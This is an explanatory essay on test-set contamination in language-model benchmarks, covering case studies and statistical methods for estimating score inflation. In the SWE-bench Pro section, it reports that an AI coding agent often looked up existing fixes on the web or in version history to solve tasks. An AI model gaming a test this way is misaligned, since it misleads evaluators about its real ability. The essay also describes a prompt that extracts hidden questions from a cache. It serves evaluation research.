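Al-Lawati and colleagues propose a way to publish a test without publishing its questions as text. When a language model processes a question, it stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache. The model can generate the answer from this cache and one more set of numbers for the last token, but ordinary training requires the tokens themselves. A benchmark's makers could therefore publish these numbers and the answers while keeping the wording secret.

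They call the result a contamination-resistant dataset. It should work about as well as the original test, be impractical to turn back into text, and be usable with many different models. The last requirement is difficult because each model has its own internal format. They propose encoding the questions with one widely used model, then translating the resulting numbers into other models' formats. Experiments that joined parts of different networks suggest this translation is possible, but the paper does not test a complete benchmark of this kind.

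Translation would bring back the problem of unequal difficulty. If translation works less well for models that are very different from the encoding model, those models will score lower even if they are just as capable. Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest checking this by running existing benchmarks in both forms. Developers of closed models would also have to let evaluators insert data directly into the network, which a normal chat service does not allow.

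The questions may not stay hidden either. Al-Lawati and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have recovered text from such caches, although the attacks work less well on many newer models. Anyone who can run the encoding model could also try a much simpler attack, which is to load the cache and add an instruction to repeat the question word for word. If the cache holds enough information for the model to solve the problem, it may well hold enough for the model to repeat the question. The makers could keep the encoding model private, but then outsiders would again have to trust them.

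The cache's size is a smaller obstacle. A cache for 100,000 tokens takes about 50 gigabytes with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, but Al-Lawati and colleagues estimate that compression could reduce this to 350 megabytes. The method suits tests with separate questions and answers much better than long conversations or tasks in which an agent's actions change what it sees next. It would also do nothing about contamination from the documents a test is based on.

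### Problems nobody had solved

An unsolved problem has no known answer that could leak into the training data. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) reports that the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The models found the proof on October 18, and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, followed the next day. OpenAI published both on October 26. The result also implies, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

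The models had presumably trained on earlier papers about these problems, but mathematicians had the same papers, and the conjecture had remained open since 1991. This exposure is not contamination, because the ability being tested is learning techniques from the literature and combining them into a new proof. Researchers also don't need to calibrate the difficulty against an older test.

A proof like this shows that the models can do original mathematics at a very high level. It doesn't show their success rate, because it doesn't reveal how many other problems they tried and failed to solve. It also doesn't show that a score on any particular benchmark is accurate. A model that can prove a famous conjecture may still have gained several points on a programming benchmark from leaked questions, and those points could decide which of two models a company buys.

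## Four cases in which a capability gain was called into question

### Random rewards and Qwen2.5

In 2025, several research groups reported that they had improved a language model's performance in mathematics while giving it little or no information about which answers were right. Most of these results came from Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. In one study, *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of how errors in rewards affect training, the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct.

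The random rewards, which did not depend on whether an answer was correct, produced 74% of the improvement that correct feedback did. That leaves only about 8 points to attribute to what the model learned from correct feedback.

In this kind of training, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and the method makes answers with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable. If the rewards are random, a good answer is as likely to lose probability as to gain it, so the changes should roughly cancel.

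Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already been trained on the test questions. When they repeated the experiment, the model again improved with random rewards, and even when they rewarded it for matching a popular wrong answer. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size, gained little or got worse.

They then cut off the test questions partway through and had the models continue. One MATH-500 question begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed it, word for word, as a question about when 2^24 is a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama made up a different question. The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a question exactly after seeing the first 60%:

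| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two tests appeared after Qwen2.5's release, so they provide the baseline that the fill-in probes of MMLU lacked. The low rate on Minerva Math, which dates from 2022, shows that a model does not necessarily memorize an old, public test.

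When shown only 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the correct final answer 53.6% of the time, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, the rates were 2% for Qwen and 1% for Llama. This is very clear evidence of memorization. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that Qwen's own technical report mentions possible contamination, because the training and validation problems in the MATH dataset are so similar.

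Even so, a model can have memorized a test and still owe its improvement to something else. Wu and colleagues therefore wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems, which they called RandomCalculation. It combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into expressions with up to 20 steps. The model cannot have memorized the answers. Many of them are long decimals, so an all-or-nothing reward would almost never have rewarded the model. Wu and colleagues gave partial credit instead:

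reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*|/|*b*|, 1)

Here *a* is the model's answer and *b* is the correct one. The actual formula also adds a tiny constant to |*b*| to avoid division by zero. If the correct answer is 100, an answer of 100.5 earns about 0.75 and one of 110 earns 0.45.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and checked its progress on 300 others, once with five-step problems and once with ten-step ones. With correct rewards, it improved steadily until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, it improved slightly and erratically on the five-step problems, and that gain faded on the ten-step ones. When they rewarded wrong answers and penalized correct ones, its performance collapsed.

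Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination is the main cause of the gain on MATH-500. They reason that if random rewards improved real mathematical skill, they should also have raised scores on RandomCalculation, a new set of arithmetic problems. But RandomCalculation also tests long chains of exact arithmetic and uses a different reward, and a habit that helps with competition problems may be useless there.

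Shao and colleagues' explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math has a habit of reasoning by writing out computer code, which tends to help with these problems, and that random rewards make it do so more often. Both groups think the effect comes from clipping, the limit on how far one training step can change the model. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, a token's new probability could move freely between 0.8 and 1.2 times the old one. On average, random rewards push a token's probability back up when it falls below the lower limit and back down when it rises above the upper one.

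A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6. It can cross either one, so the pushes tend to balance. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach. It can cross only the lower limit, 0.68, so it only gets pushed up. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model already strongly tends to write, which could be a memorized solution or just as easily code, and knowing the mechanism is not enough to tell which.

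Wu and colleagues also compared the model's answers before and after training with random rewards. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap in wording was 0.60 for MATH-500 and about 0.25 for the arithmetic. They take the higher overlap on MATH-500 as a sign that the model was retrieving memorized solutions. The evidence is fairly weak, because a model may also repeat itself more on familiar kinds of problem whose answers it has never seen.

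Some of the gain came from an unfairly low starting score rather than from memory or mathematical skill. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse when researchers put the questions into its official chat template, the fixed layout that separates a user's message from the reply. Its developers had not trained this base model on the template. Wu and colleagues found that the gains from reinforcement learning largely restored the accuracy the model already had without the template.

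*Checking the Checkers* describes another view: that the effect depends mainly on how strong a model is. Supporters of this view argue that clipping is too weak to carry a useful signal, and they found gains in models outside the Qwen family. A later paper, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), points in the same direction. It trained models with random rewards on strings of random tokens that contained no mathematics problem. In one version, the tokens came with instructions to solve a math problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. In the other, the model saw only the tokens. The two versions produced sharply different outcomes in OLMo 2 as well as in Qwen and Llama models. The paper concludes that random rewards can make abilities the model already has easier to use, provided the prompt brings them out.

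That experiment weakens the argument that only a contaminated model could benefit from random rewards. It does not exclude contamination in Qwen's case, because a model can also learn to use memorized answers more readily.

*Checking the Checkers* considers the dispute unresolved because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. It adds that the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, which Qwen2.5 cannot have memorized, although that contest has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. Qwen2.5 had clearly memorized much of MATH-500, but nobody has shown how many of the 21.4 points came from memory. Even without that figure, a gain on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5 is poor evidence that a new training method works, because random rewards can produce most of it.

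### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bugs and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of each problem and the code as it was before the fix. It must change the code to pass hidden tests, some of which check the fix and some of which check that nothing else has broken. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems from the original benchmark and discarding the flawed ones.

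For about a year and a half, developers used the benchmark to compare their best models. In the six months before February 2026, the top score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%. Then OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to stop too. OpenAI gave two reasons. Faulty tests reject good work, which lowers scores, and leaked solutions raise scores by helping a model pass without doing the work.

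To look for faulty tests, OpenAI picked the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems:

| Fault | Share of the 138 | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| The tests demand details that a correct solution doesn't need | 35.5% | 49 |
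| The tests check for features the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

One problem is to add support for Python's type hints to a tool that draws diagrams of programs. The hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, which the description doesn't mention, so a correct solution fails without a function of that name. Another problem comes from a change that fixed three bugs. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

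The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI selected because a strong model had trouble with them. But the roughly 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full 500. If no model could solve them legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the record at the time. This ceiling is rough, because OpenAI describes the faulty problems as extremely difficult or impossible and some may be solvable, but it is low enough to make further gains suspicious.

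OpenAI's own results supported the suspicion. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, which involves the software Django, the hidden tests require a parameter named edit_only that the description doesn't ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that such a parameter had perhaps appeared around Django 4.1, which is correct. In a case like this, the two faults reinforce each other, because a model that has read about the later version can meet an unstated requirement that blocks a model working only from the description.

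Thirty-one problems are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the whole six-month improvement. Leaks may explain only part of that improvement, because earlier models may have solved some of these problems too, and a model can occasionally guess an unstated requirement. OpenAI reports that models do better on problems they have seen, but it doesn't estimate how much better or give a score without the suspect problems.

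OpenAI then tested other companies' models for contamination too. For each problem, GPT-5 received the description, the official fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to get GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash to reveal details that the tested model could know only from training. One model judged how much each reply revealed, another checked that GPT-5 had not supplied the answer itself, and people reviewed the most serious examples that OpenAI published. All three tested models could reproduce parts of some problems or fixes, but some of the published examples are more convincing than others.

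The strongest case involves Gemini 3 Flash. Given only a problem's identification number, the model produced a close version of the description and the complete fix, including the correct line numbers. This is hard to explain unless the model had been exposed to the fix.

GPT-5.2 had more help. Its hint from GPT-5 was that the login code "shouldn't make a database query when username is None", which suggests half of the fix. GPT-5.2 also recalled that the new condition checks for a missing password, but it placed the condition a few lines too early, before the code that looks for the username under another name. That would have broken some logins that the real fix allows.

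Claude Opus 4.5 quoted several lines of code that a fix to the astronomy software Astropy had removed, along with the comment above them. OpenAI treats this as recall of the fix, but those lines were in Astropy before the fix, so a model could have memorized them from the old code alone. The model can read the old code during the test, so having memorized it gives little advantage.

The other evidence is still enough to show that the benchmark leaked. Like OpenAI, the research organization Epoch AI has doubts about the benchmark, and now labels it "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*.

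OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement until better private tests were ready. It found some leaks there too, but they were rarer and less serious, and no model produced a complete official fix word for word.

Four months later, Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, found a different leak. Its results appear in an automatically written Chinese news brief, DoNews' *Cursor研究发现编程AI在基准测试中频繁“作弊”* (2026). In 63% of the SWE-bench Pro problems that Claude Opus 4.8 solved, it had looked up the existing fix. It usually found the fix on the web (57%) and sometimes in the project's stored version history (9%). Cursor repeated the test with both sources blocked:

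| Model | Normal score | Web and history blocked | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points |
| Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points |

The lookups affected the score less than the 63% suggests. If Opus 4.8 looked up the fix for 63% of the problems it solved, those problems account for about 55 of its 87 points. It lost only 14 points with the web blocked, so it could apparently solve about three quarters of those problems anyway. Some of the 14 points may also reflect lost access to ordinary documentation, which programmers are allowed to read. But blocking the web doesn't remove fixes that a model memorized in training, so the 73.0% may still be inflated.

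The leaks also narrowed Opus 4.8's lead over Composer 2.5, which was 12.4 points in the normal test and 19.0 in the blocked one. Composer 2.5 is Cursor's own model, and its score fell the most, so the company probably didn't design the check to make itself look good.

By late 2026, SWE-bench Pro seems to have lost much of its standing. Cursor still included it when presenting Grok 4.5 in July, but Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports eight other tests instead. In November, an independent ranking of coding agents, Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*, combined three benchmarks, none of which was SWE-bench Pro. Leaks may not be the only reason, since a test on which a model scores 87% leaves less room to tell the best models apart, and the newer tests contain longer tasks.

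### Rephrased GPQA questions in an open model's training data

GPQA Diamond has 198 very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. In July 2026, a critic objected that the training mixture of a new open model contained lightly reworded versions of these questions. The critic attributed about 70% of the model's lead over Nemotron 3 Nano, a comparable open model, to this one test.

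The objection is serious because the *LeakScale* experiment showed that light rewording does not protect against contamination. But the 70% is the share of the lead that comes from GPQA Diamond, and the rewordings may account for only part of that share.

In an invented example, one model leads another by an average of 2 points across ten tests, or 20 points in total. GPQA Diamond contributes 14 of those points, or 70% of the lead. If the leading model would have been 4 points ahead on that test without the reworded questions, contamination accounts for 10 of the 20 points, or half the lead. If it would have been 14 points ahead anyway, contamination accounts for none of the lead. Leaving the test out gives a safer comparison and reduces the lead to 6 points in total over nine tests, or about 0.7 points on average.

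With only 198 questions, a lead of a few points could also be chance. The best check would be to remove the reworded questions, train the model again and compare the two versions. Because the data is open, outsiders with enough computing power could do this. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes similar releases of training data for the comparison model, so outsiders can search that data for GPQA questions too.

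### Grok 4.5 and CursorBench

SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4.5 on July 8, 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it was the company's first model since acquiring Cursor, and that the two had trained it together. Cursor runs its own benchmark for coding agents, CursorBench. According to Epoch AI, the tasks come from real sessions in Cursor's programming tool, require changes to several files and are deliberately ambiguous. Many involve Cursor's internal code, which is not on the web and was therefore supposed to reduce contamination.

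Cursor disclosed in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that the model "has an advantage on CursorBench" because an earlier snapshot of Cursor's codebase had accidentally entered the training data. Cursor said the exact impact was unclear and left the CursorBench score out of its launch chart. It also said it had removed the snapshot from the data for future models and was working on a larger update to the benchmark.

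Cursor did publish the score on the public leaderboard for version 3.2 of the benchmark, where it marks Grok 4.5 with an asterisk and repeats the disclosure below the table. At its highest listed setting, the model scored 66.7%, level with one version of Claude Opus 5 and 3.8 points behind the leader, Claude Fable 5, at less than a tenth of the leader's cost per task. Cursor's product page *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt* lists CursorBench among the results in its chart but does not mention the snapshot.

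How much the snapshot helped depends on whether it included the finished changes that the tasks ask for. If it did, the model was trained on the answers. If the snapshot was older than those changes, it contained only information about how the code was organized, which would still save the model work but would not give it the solutions. Cursor has not said whether the changes were included. It could find out by comparing the model's scores on tasks whose solutions are older than the snapshot with its scores on tasks whose solutions are newer.

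Grok 4.5 did less well against rival models on other coding tests than on CursorBench, which hints that its CursorBench score may overstate its ability. *Model Drop*, a newsletter, reports that Grok 4.5 trailed Claude Opus 4.8 by 4.5 points on SWE-bench Pro. On CursorBench, it was 4.4 points ahead of the best Opus 4.8 result. On DeepSWE 1.1, it scored 53% and Fable 5 scored 70%, a much wider gap than on CursorBench.

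We would expect this pattern if the snapshot helped, but Grok 4.5's experience with similar work could also explain it. The model trained on trillions of tokens of data from Cursor, including records of developers working with AI agents. That should make it better at the kind of work Cursor's users do and raise its score on a benchmark built from their sessions. Opus 4.8 may also have looked up some of the fixes counted in its SWE-bench Pro score. Comparing results across the tests therefore cannot isolate the effect of the snapshot.

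The same question arose with the next model, Grok 4.6, which Musk announced on August 21 had taken first place on CursorBench. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026) reports a score of 70.8%, just ahead of Fable 5's 70.5%. Cursor had promised to remove the snapshot for future models. But according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6*, the developers used Grok 4.5 to write fine-tuning examples for the new model, some of them in software engineering. A contaminated model can pass on memorized material through the text it writes. Cursor used other models to filter out problematic examples, but did not say whether the filters looked for traces of its own code.

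A new version of the benchmark offers a partial check. Cursor added longer problems in CursorBench 4.0, covering tasks such as investigating code and working out what a user intends. The results below for GPT-5.6 Sol come from the same model at the same setting, but Grok 4.6 ran at a lower setting on the new version:

| Model | CursorBench 3.2 | CursorBench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 70.8% (extra high) | 40.4% (high) |
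| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.2% (max) | 41.7% (max) |

Grok 4.6 went from 3.6 points ahead to 1.3 points behind. Contamination of the old version could have caused this change, but so could the lower setting or the different type of task. Grok 4.7 later scored 46.3% on the new version at the extra high setting, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the leak does not fully explain the Grok models' strength in coding.

### What made discovery possible

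Wu and colleagues could not search Qwen2.5's training data, but they had the model's weights, so they could train it with random rewards. Outsiders cannot do this with most commercial models. They also tested it on questions from new contests, which it could not have seen, and on generated arithmetic problems, whose answers it could not have memorized. If they had only had access to a chat service, they could still have tried the truncated questions, but they could not have tested whether memory explained the gain.

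OpenAI's audit mostly needed labor, not special access. Engineers reviewed each of 138 problems at least six times, for a total of at least 828 reviews, and they could find faulty tests because both the tests and the official fixes were public. The clue about edit_only did depend on special access, because it came from GPT-5.2's own reasoning, which outside users normally cannot read in full. OpenAI also had an advantage in judging how serious the problem was, because it knew which problems its own models had unexpectedly solved.

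Outsiders could find the reworded GPQA questions, like the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's data, because the training data was open. Counting published cases of contamination would therefore make open developers look worse than closed ones, even if both were equally careful.

Outsiders had almost no chance of finding the CursorBench leak. Neither the training data nor Cursor's internal code was public, so they could not have searched the data for the code. An unusually high score might have made them suspicious, but Grok 4.5 scored below the leader, and its score fit Cursor's account of a model trained on its users' work. Only the developers could connect the snapshot with the test, and the public learned about the leak because the developers chose to add a footnote.

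## Deciding whether a measured gain is real

In most of these cases, people could show that test questions had leaked but not how many points the leak was worth. Someone who has to choose a model, or decide whether to release one, can rarely wait for a complete answer. It makes sense to start with cheap checks that may settle the matter early and leave the expensive ones for last:

| Step | Result that would change the verdict | When to stop |
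|---|---|---|
| State the claim | The claim concerns only the score on this test, so contamination cannot make it false | Immediately, in that case |
| Rule out scoring faults | The gain disappears when the same procedure scores both models | If no gain remains |
| Search the training data | Test questions or close variants turn up | After a clear find, since further copies won't show how many points they added |
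| Probe the model | The model reproduces details it could know only from the test | After a clear find, or if the probe fails on models with known training data |
| Retest on new questions | The gain shrinks or disappears | At a number of questions chosen in advance |
| Estimate the inflation | One model's score is more inflated than the other's | When doubts about the assumptions outweigh the sampling error |
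| Report a range | The range contains values that call for different decisions | When every value in the range leads to the same decision |

### The claim and the scoring

A new model can truly score 10 points higher on a public mathematics test even if every question leaked, but that score alone doesn't show that it is better at mathematics. The evaluator should also decide how large a gain would matter before seeing the results. A company might switch models for an improvement of 3 points but not for 1. If it sets the threshold afterwards, it will be tempted to choose one that the new model reaches.

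If a claim is only about which of two models is better, inflating both scores equally does no harm. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* ranked 47 public models on the original questions of four benchmarks and again on reworded ones. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. With newly written questions, the correlation was 0.972. These results are more reassuring for comparisons within one generation of models than for comparisons between a new model and its predecessor because, as the paper points out, newer models tend to be both more capable and more exposed to the test questions. Even within a generation, the evidence is limited to models from 2024 or earlier.

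The next check is for scoring faults, which can create or hide a gain without any change in the models. In the first run of the *CleanScore* audit, two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and SmolLM2-1.7B, both got 47.5% of 200 GSM8K questions right. But a 320-token limit had cut off about 41% of the Qwen model's answers, and the model rarely used the answer format that the scoring program expected. With a higher limit and a more tolerant program, the Qwen model led by 21 points, 69.5% to 48.5%.

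Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get different scores on two runs. According to *evalci* (2026), this difference between runs can exceed the reported gap between two different models. Running each model several times is an easy way to check whether there is a gain to explain.

### Looking for exposure

An evaluator with a good test made of new questions doesn't need to search the training data or probe the model for leaked ones. If a gain persists on questions the model cannot have seen, it is real even if the old questions leaked. Searching and probing are still useful when new questions are expensive to write, or when someone needs to know why a score fell.

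If a method clearly finds leaked test questions, an evaluator should distrust the public score until a retest confirms it. A clean result should change the verdict only if the method would probably have found a leak. Evaluators can learn whether it would by trying it on models whose exposure is known. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports this kind of trial for a method that measures changes in a model's output. The paper tests the method on two samples from the same model, where any measured difference would have to be an error, and on known changes that it ought to detect.

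If nobody can write a fresh test, the evaluator can compare the questions a probe marks as familiar with the rest. Familiar questions are often easier, though, so *Excess Separability* (2026) suggests giving every question to models that predate the benchmark and measuring its difficulty by the share that solve it. The evaluator then compares familiar and unfamiliar questions of equal difficulty. This creates a smaller problem, because the questions that are easiest for old models may not be the easiest for new ones.

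### What makes a good retest

To check whether a gain is real, the test questions should be new, not just reworded. *CleanScore* trained four small models on 100 leaked GSM8K questions and compared their results on those with results on 100 held-back questions. On average, the leak added 25 points on the original wording and 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. Comparing scores on the original and reworded questions would have revealed only 6 of the 25 points. The 95% range for the share of the inflation that carried over to paraphrases runs from half to all, so a reworded test could miss the inflation entirely.

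New questions can differ too much from the old ones for a fair comparison. In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) compared scores on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, and estimated that Microsoft's Phi-2 had a GSM8K score inflated by 36 points. They suspect that much of this inflation is unrelated to leaks. GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, but their version of MathQA required it to choose an option immediately, which particularly handicaps a small model trained to reason step by step.

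To tell inflated scores from a difference in test difficulty, the evaluator also needs a reference model that has not seen the public test. Few such models exist. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* examined a collection of 12 models and 11 benchmarks and found no such model for 9 of the benchmarks. A larger collection of 69 models had a few, but they were old and much weaker than the rest.

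### A worked example

Suppose that a public test and a fresh test have 500 questions each. Three models take both:

| Model | Public test | Fresh test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 82 | 70 | 12 |
| Its predecessor | 72 | 64 | 8 |
| Reference model, certainly clean | 60 | 56 | 4 |

The reference model cannot have seen the public questions, so its difference of 4 points shows how much harder the fresh test is. Subtracting that from the new model's difference gives the inflation of its public score:

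(82 − 70) − (60 − 56) = 8 points

The same calculation gives 4 points for the predecessor.

Each of these scores has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* the number of questions. For the four scores in the equation, the errors are about 1.7, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.2 points. If they are independent, the error on the inflation is the square root of the sum of their squares:

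√(1.7² + 2.0² + 2.2² + 2.2²) ≈ 4.1 points

The 95% range is about two errors either way, so the new model's score could be inflated by anything from nothing to 16 points.

The new model gained 10 points over its predecessor on the public test and 6 on the fresh one. Its public score was inflated by 8 points and its predecessor's by 4, so only the extra 4 points count against the public gain. That leaves 6 points, the same as the gain on the fresh test. Subtracting all 8 would understate the gain as 2 points, because it ignores the predecessor's inflation.

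The gain on the fresh test has a standard error of about 3 points, so its 95% range runs from just above 0 to 12. The new model is probably better, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain. The results also don't establish that the gain on the public test was inflated, because the difference between the two gains is 4 points and its standard error is also 4.

The fresh gain doesn't depend on the reference model's scores, so a buyer who only wants to know whether the new model is better doesn't need a reference model, provided the fresh test is fair to both candidates. A reference model is needed to determine whether the new model's ability deserves an 82 or a 74 on the public scale.

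### Errors that are not independent

The calculation treated the two models' results on the fresh test as unrelated. But the models answer the same questions and often fail on the same ones, so the luck they share cancels when their results are compared. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends comparing models question by question for this reason.

In the example, the new model got 350 fresh questions right and its predecessor 320. If the two models' results were unrelated, exactly one model would be right on about 222 questions. Suppose the actual number was 90, with the new model right on 60 and its predecessor on 30. The error on the gain would fall from 3.0 to 1.9 points, and the 95% range would narrow to between 2 and 10 points.

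If the estimated gain stayed at 6 points, a company that needs to be confident of a gain above 3 would have to reduce the error to about 1.5. That would take about 750 fresh questions with the paired comparison and about 1,900 without it. The company should set the number of questions before it starts, because an evaluator who keeps adding questions until the result looks convincing will sometimes stop when chance has inflated the gain.

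Other kinds of dependence make the true error larger. If a program records 10 answers to each of 500 questions and treats them as 5,000 separate results, it can report an error about a third of its true size. Questions written from one template cause the same problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the error on the inflation estimate in the example were too small by that much, the real error would be between 7 and 10 points instead of 4.

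### A difficulty gap that changes with ability

The calculation also assumed that the fresh test is 4 points harder for every model. The only evidence for this came from a model that scores in the fifties, but the correction was applied to one that scores 70.

The assumption can fail in harmless ways. Suppose the whole gap comes from the fresh test's answer key, in which 1 answer in 15 is wrong. The reference model's score then drops from 60 to 56, as observed. The new model, which scores 70 on this test, would score 75 with a correct key, so its inflation is 7 points instead of 8.

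It can also fail badly. Suppose the two tests have equally hard easy questions, but the fresh test's hard questions are much harder. A weak model fails most of the hard questions on both tests, so its score barely drops, while a strong one loses many points. If a clean model as strong as the new one would drop by 12 points, the new model's score isn't inflated.

One reference model cannot distinguish these cases. Dekoninck and colleagues used 20 reference models of varied ability, plus a simulated model that guesses at random. They fitted a smooth curve that predicts a clean model's public score from its score on the other test. In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the other test, so the curve predicts 37% on the public one. The model actually scores 72%, so its inflation is 35 points. Subtracting one test score from the other would have given 12 points.

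Dekoninck and colleagues tested the method on models they had deliberately contaminated, and its estimates closely followed the true inflation. This is good evidence that the calculation works, but they trained these models directly on the test questions, which probably has a stronger effect than training on web data that includes a few scattered copies.

The reference models may also be contaminated. In the worked example, if leaks raised the reference model's public score by 3 points, the fresh test is only 1 point harder and the new model's inflation is 11 points. The method then measures inflation relative to the reference models, which is still enough to choose between two candidates.

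### Reporting the result

The evaluator could report that the new model gained about 6 points on fresh questions, with a range of 0 to 12, and that its public score is about 8 points too high, with a range of 0 to 16. Both ranges cover only sampling error. If the difficulty gap for a strong model could plausibly differ from the measured gap by 2 points, the second range should widen to between −2 and 18.

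Leaving out this allowance can make the ranges much less reliable. In one simulation for *CleanScore*, the control questions gave an estimate of the effect of rewriting that was off by 5 points. Without an allowance, the intended 95% ranges contained the right answer only 44.5% of the time. An allowance of 2.5 points raised the figure to 93% but made the ranges about 50% wider. Since nobody knows the true mismatch in a real audit, the evaluator should show how the range changes with different allowances.

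### Where the comparison with dust holds

The BICEP2 team mistook dust for a signal despite small statistical errors, because its 7 sigma result ruled out noise and lensing but not dust. Esposito and Zhang make the same distinction between noise and systematic bias in benchmark scores.

Combining several flawed benchmarks averages out errors that differ from test to test, such as bad answer keys, which is why Kearns argues that several together should estimate an ability better than one. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the tests share. If leaked questions inflate ten scores by 5 points each, they inflate the average by 5 points too. The Keck Array's confirmation of BICEP2's B-modes had much the same problem, because it observed at the same frequency and its data contained the same dust.

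Researchers in both fields can also treat a weak check as if it ruled out contamination. The comparison with BICEP1 disfavored dust by 1.7 sigma, which Ade and colleagues later called "modest evidence". The check in the *CleanScore* audit was much weaker. In simulations with a planted 10-point advantage from leaked wording, the audit's rule detected the advantage only 5% of the time on GSM8K and 11% on another benchmark, ARC. An evaluator who thinks there is a 50% chance of such an advantage on GSM8K should lower that estimate only to about 49% if the audit finds nothing. *CleanScore* recommends that anyone who reports a negative result also report how often the method would have detected an advantage.

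The third similarity is that the contamination has to be estimated together with the target. The 2015 analysis fitted dust and r at the same time, so uncertainty about the dust widened the range for r. If an evaluator subtracts an estimated inflation of 8 points from a score of 82, the corrected score is 74. Its error is 3.7 points, not the original 1.7, because the inflation estimate is also uncertain.

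### Where it fails

Dust has a measurable frequency spectrum, but no comparable law describes how leaked test questions affect scores. In Singh's experiments, the model that gained more from exposure varied with the type of task.

The form of the leaked text can even reverse the effect of a leak. *CleanScore* trained a small model on 100 leaked science questions from ARC, with each answer given as a letter. The model's accuracy on them fell by 22 points relative to questions that had not leaked, because the scoring method compared the probabilities of the answer texts and never showed the model any letters. When the training data gave the text of the right answer instead of its letter, accuracy rose by 49 points. No correction factor from one model or test could have predicted both results.

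An evaluator who uses a fresh test doesn't need such a law, because leaked answers don't help on it, but does have to calibrate the test's difficulty.

Leaked test questions also differ from dust in that they can improve the ability being measured, whereas dust does not strengthen gravitational waves. Suppose the leaked questions taught the new model a method worth 3 points on the fresh test. Without the leak it would have scored 67 there, only 3 points more than its predecessor. The full 6-point gain is real for a buyer, because the model can now solve more problems, but half of it is spurious for a researcher who attributes it to a new training method. Comparing public and fresh scores cannot separate the two halves, which would require a model trained without the leaked questions.

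Developers can train such a model, at least in principle, because they control the training data, whereas nobody can remove the dust from the galaxy. But control over the training data also lets a developer defeat a check, on purpose or by accident. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* includes models that had trained on reworded test questions. Comparing original with reworded questions gave these models an inflation of −9 points, which made them look uncontaminated. Comparing reworded questions with entirely new ones showed an advantage of 33 points. An evaluator therefore has to consider how a developer might have prepared for a test, a problem astronomers don't have because dust doesn't change in response to their methods.

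The two cases also differ in what we can expect before measuring anything. Theories of inflation allow a wide range of values for r, and the true value may be zero or too small to detect. AI ability is rising, and the proof of the local smoothing conjecture shows progress that no leaked answer could explain. A new model is therefore likely to be better than its predecessor.

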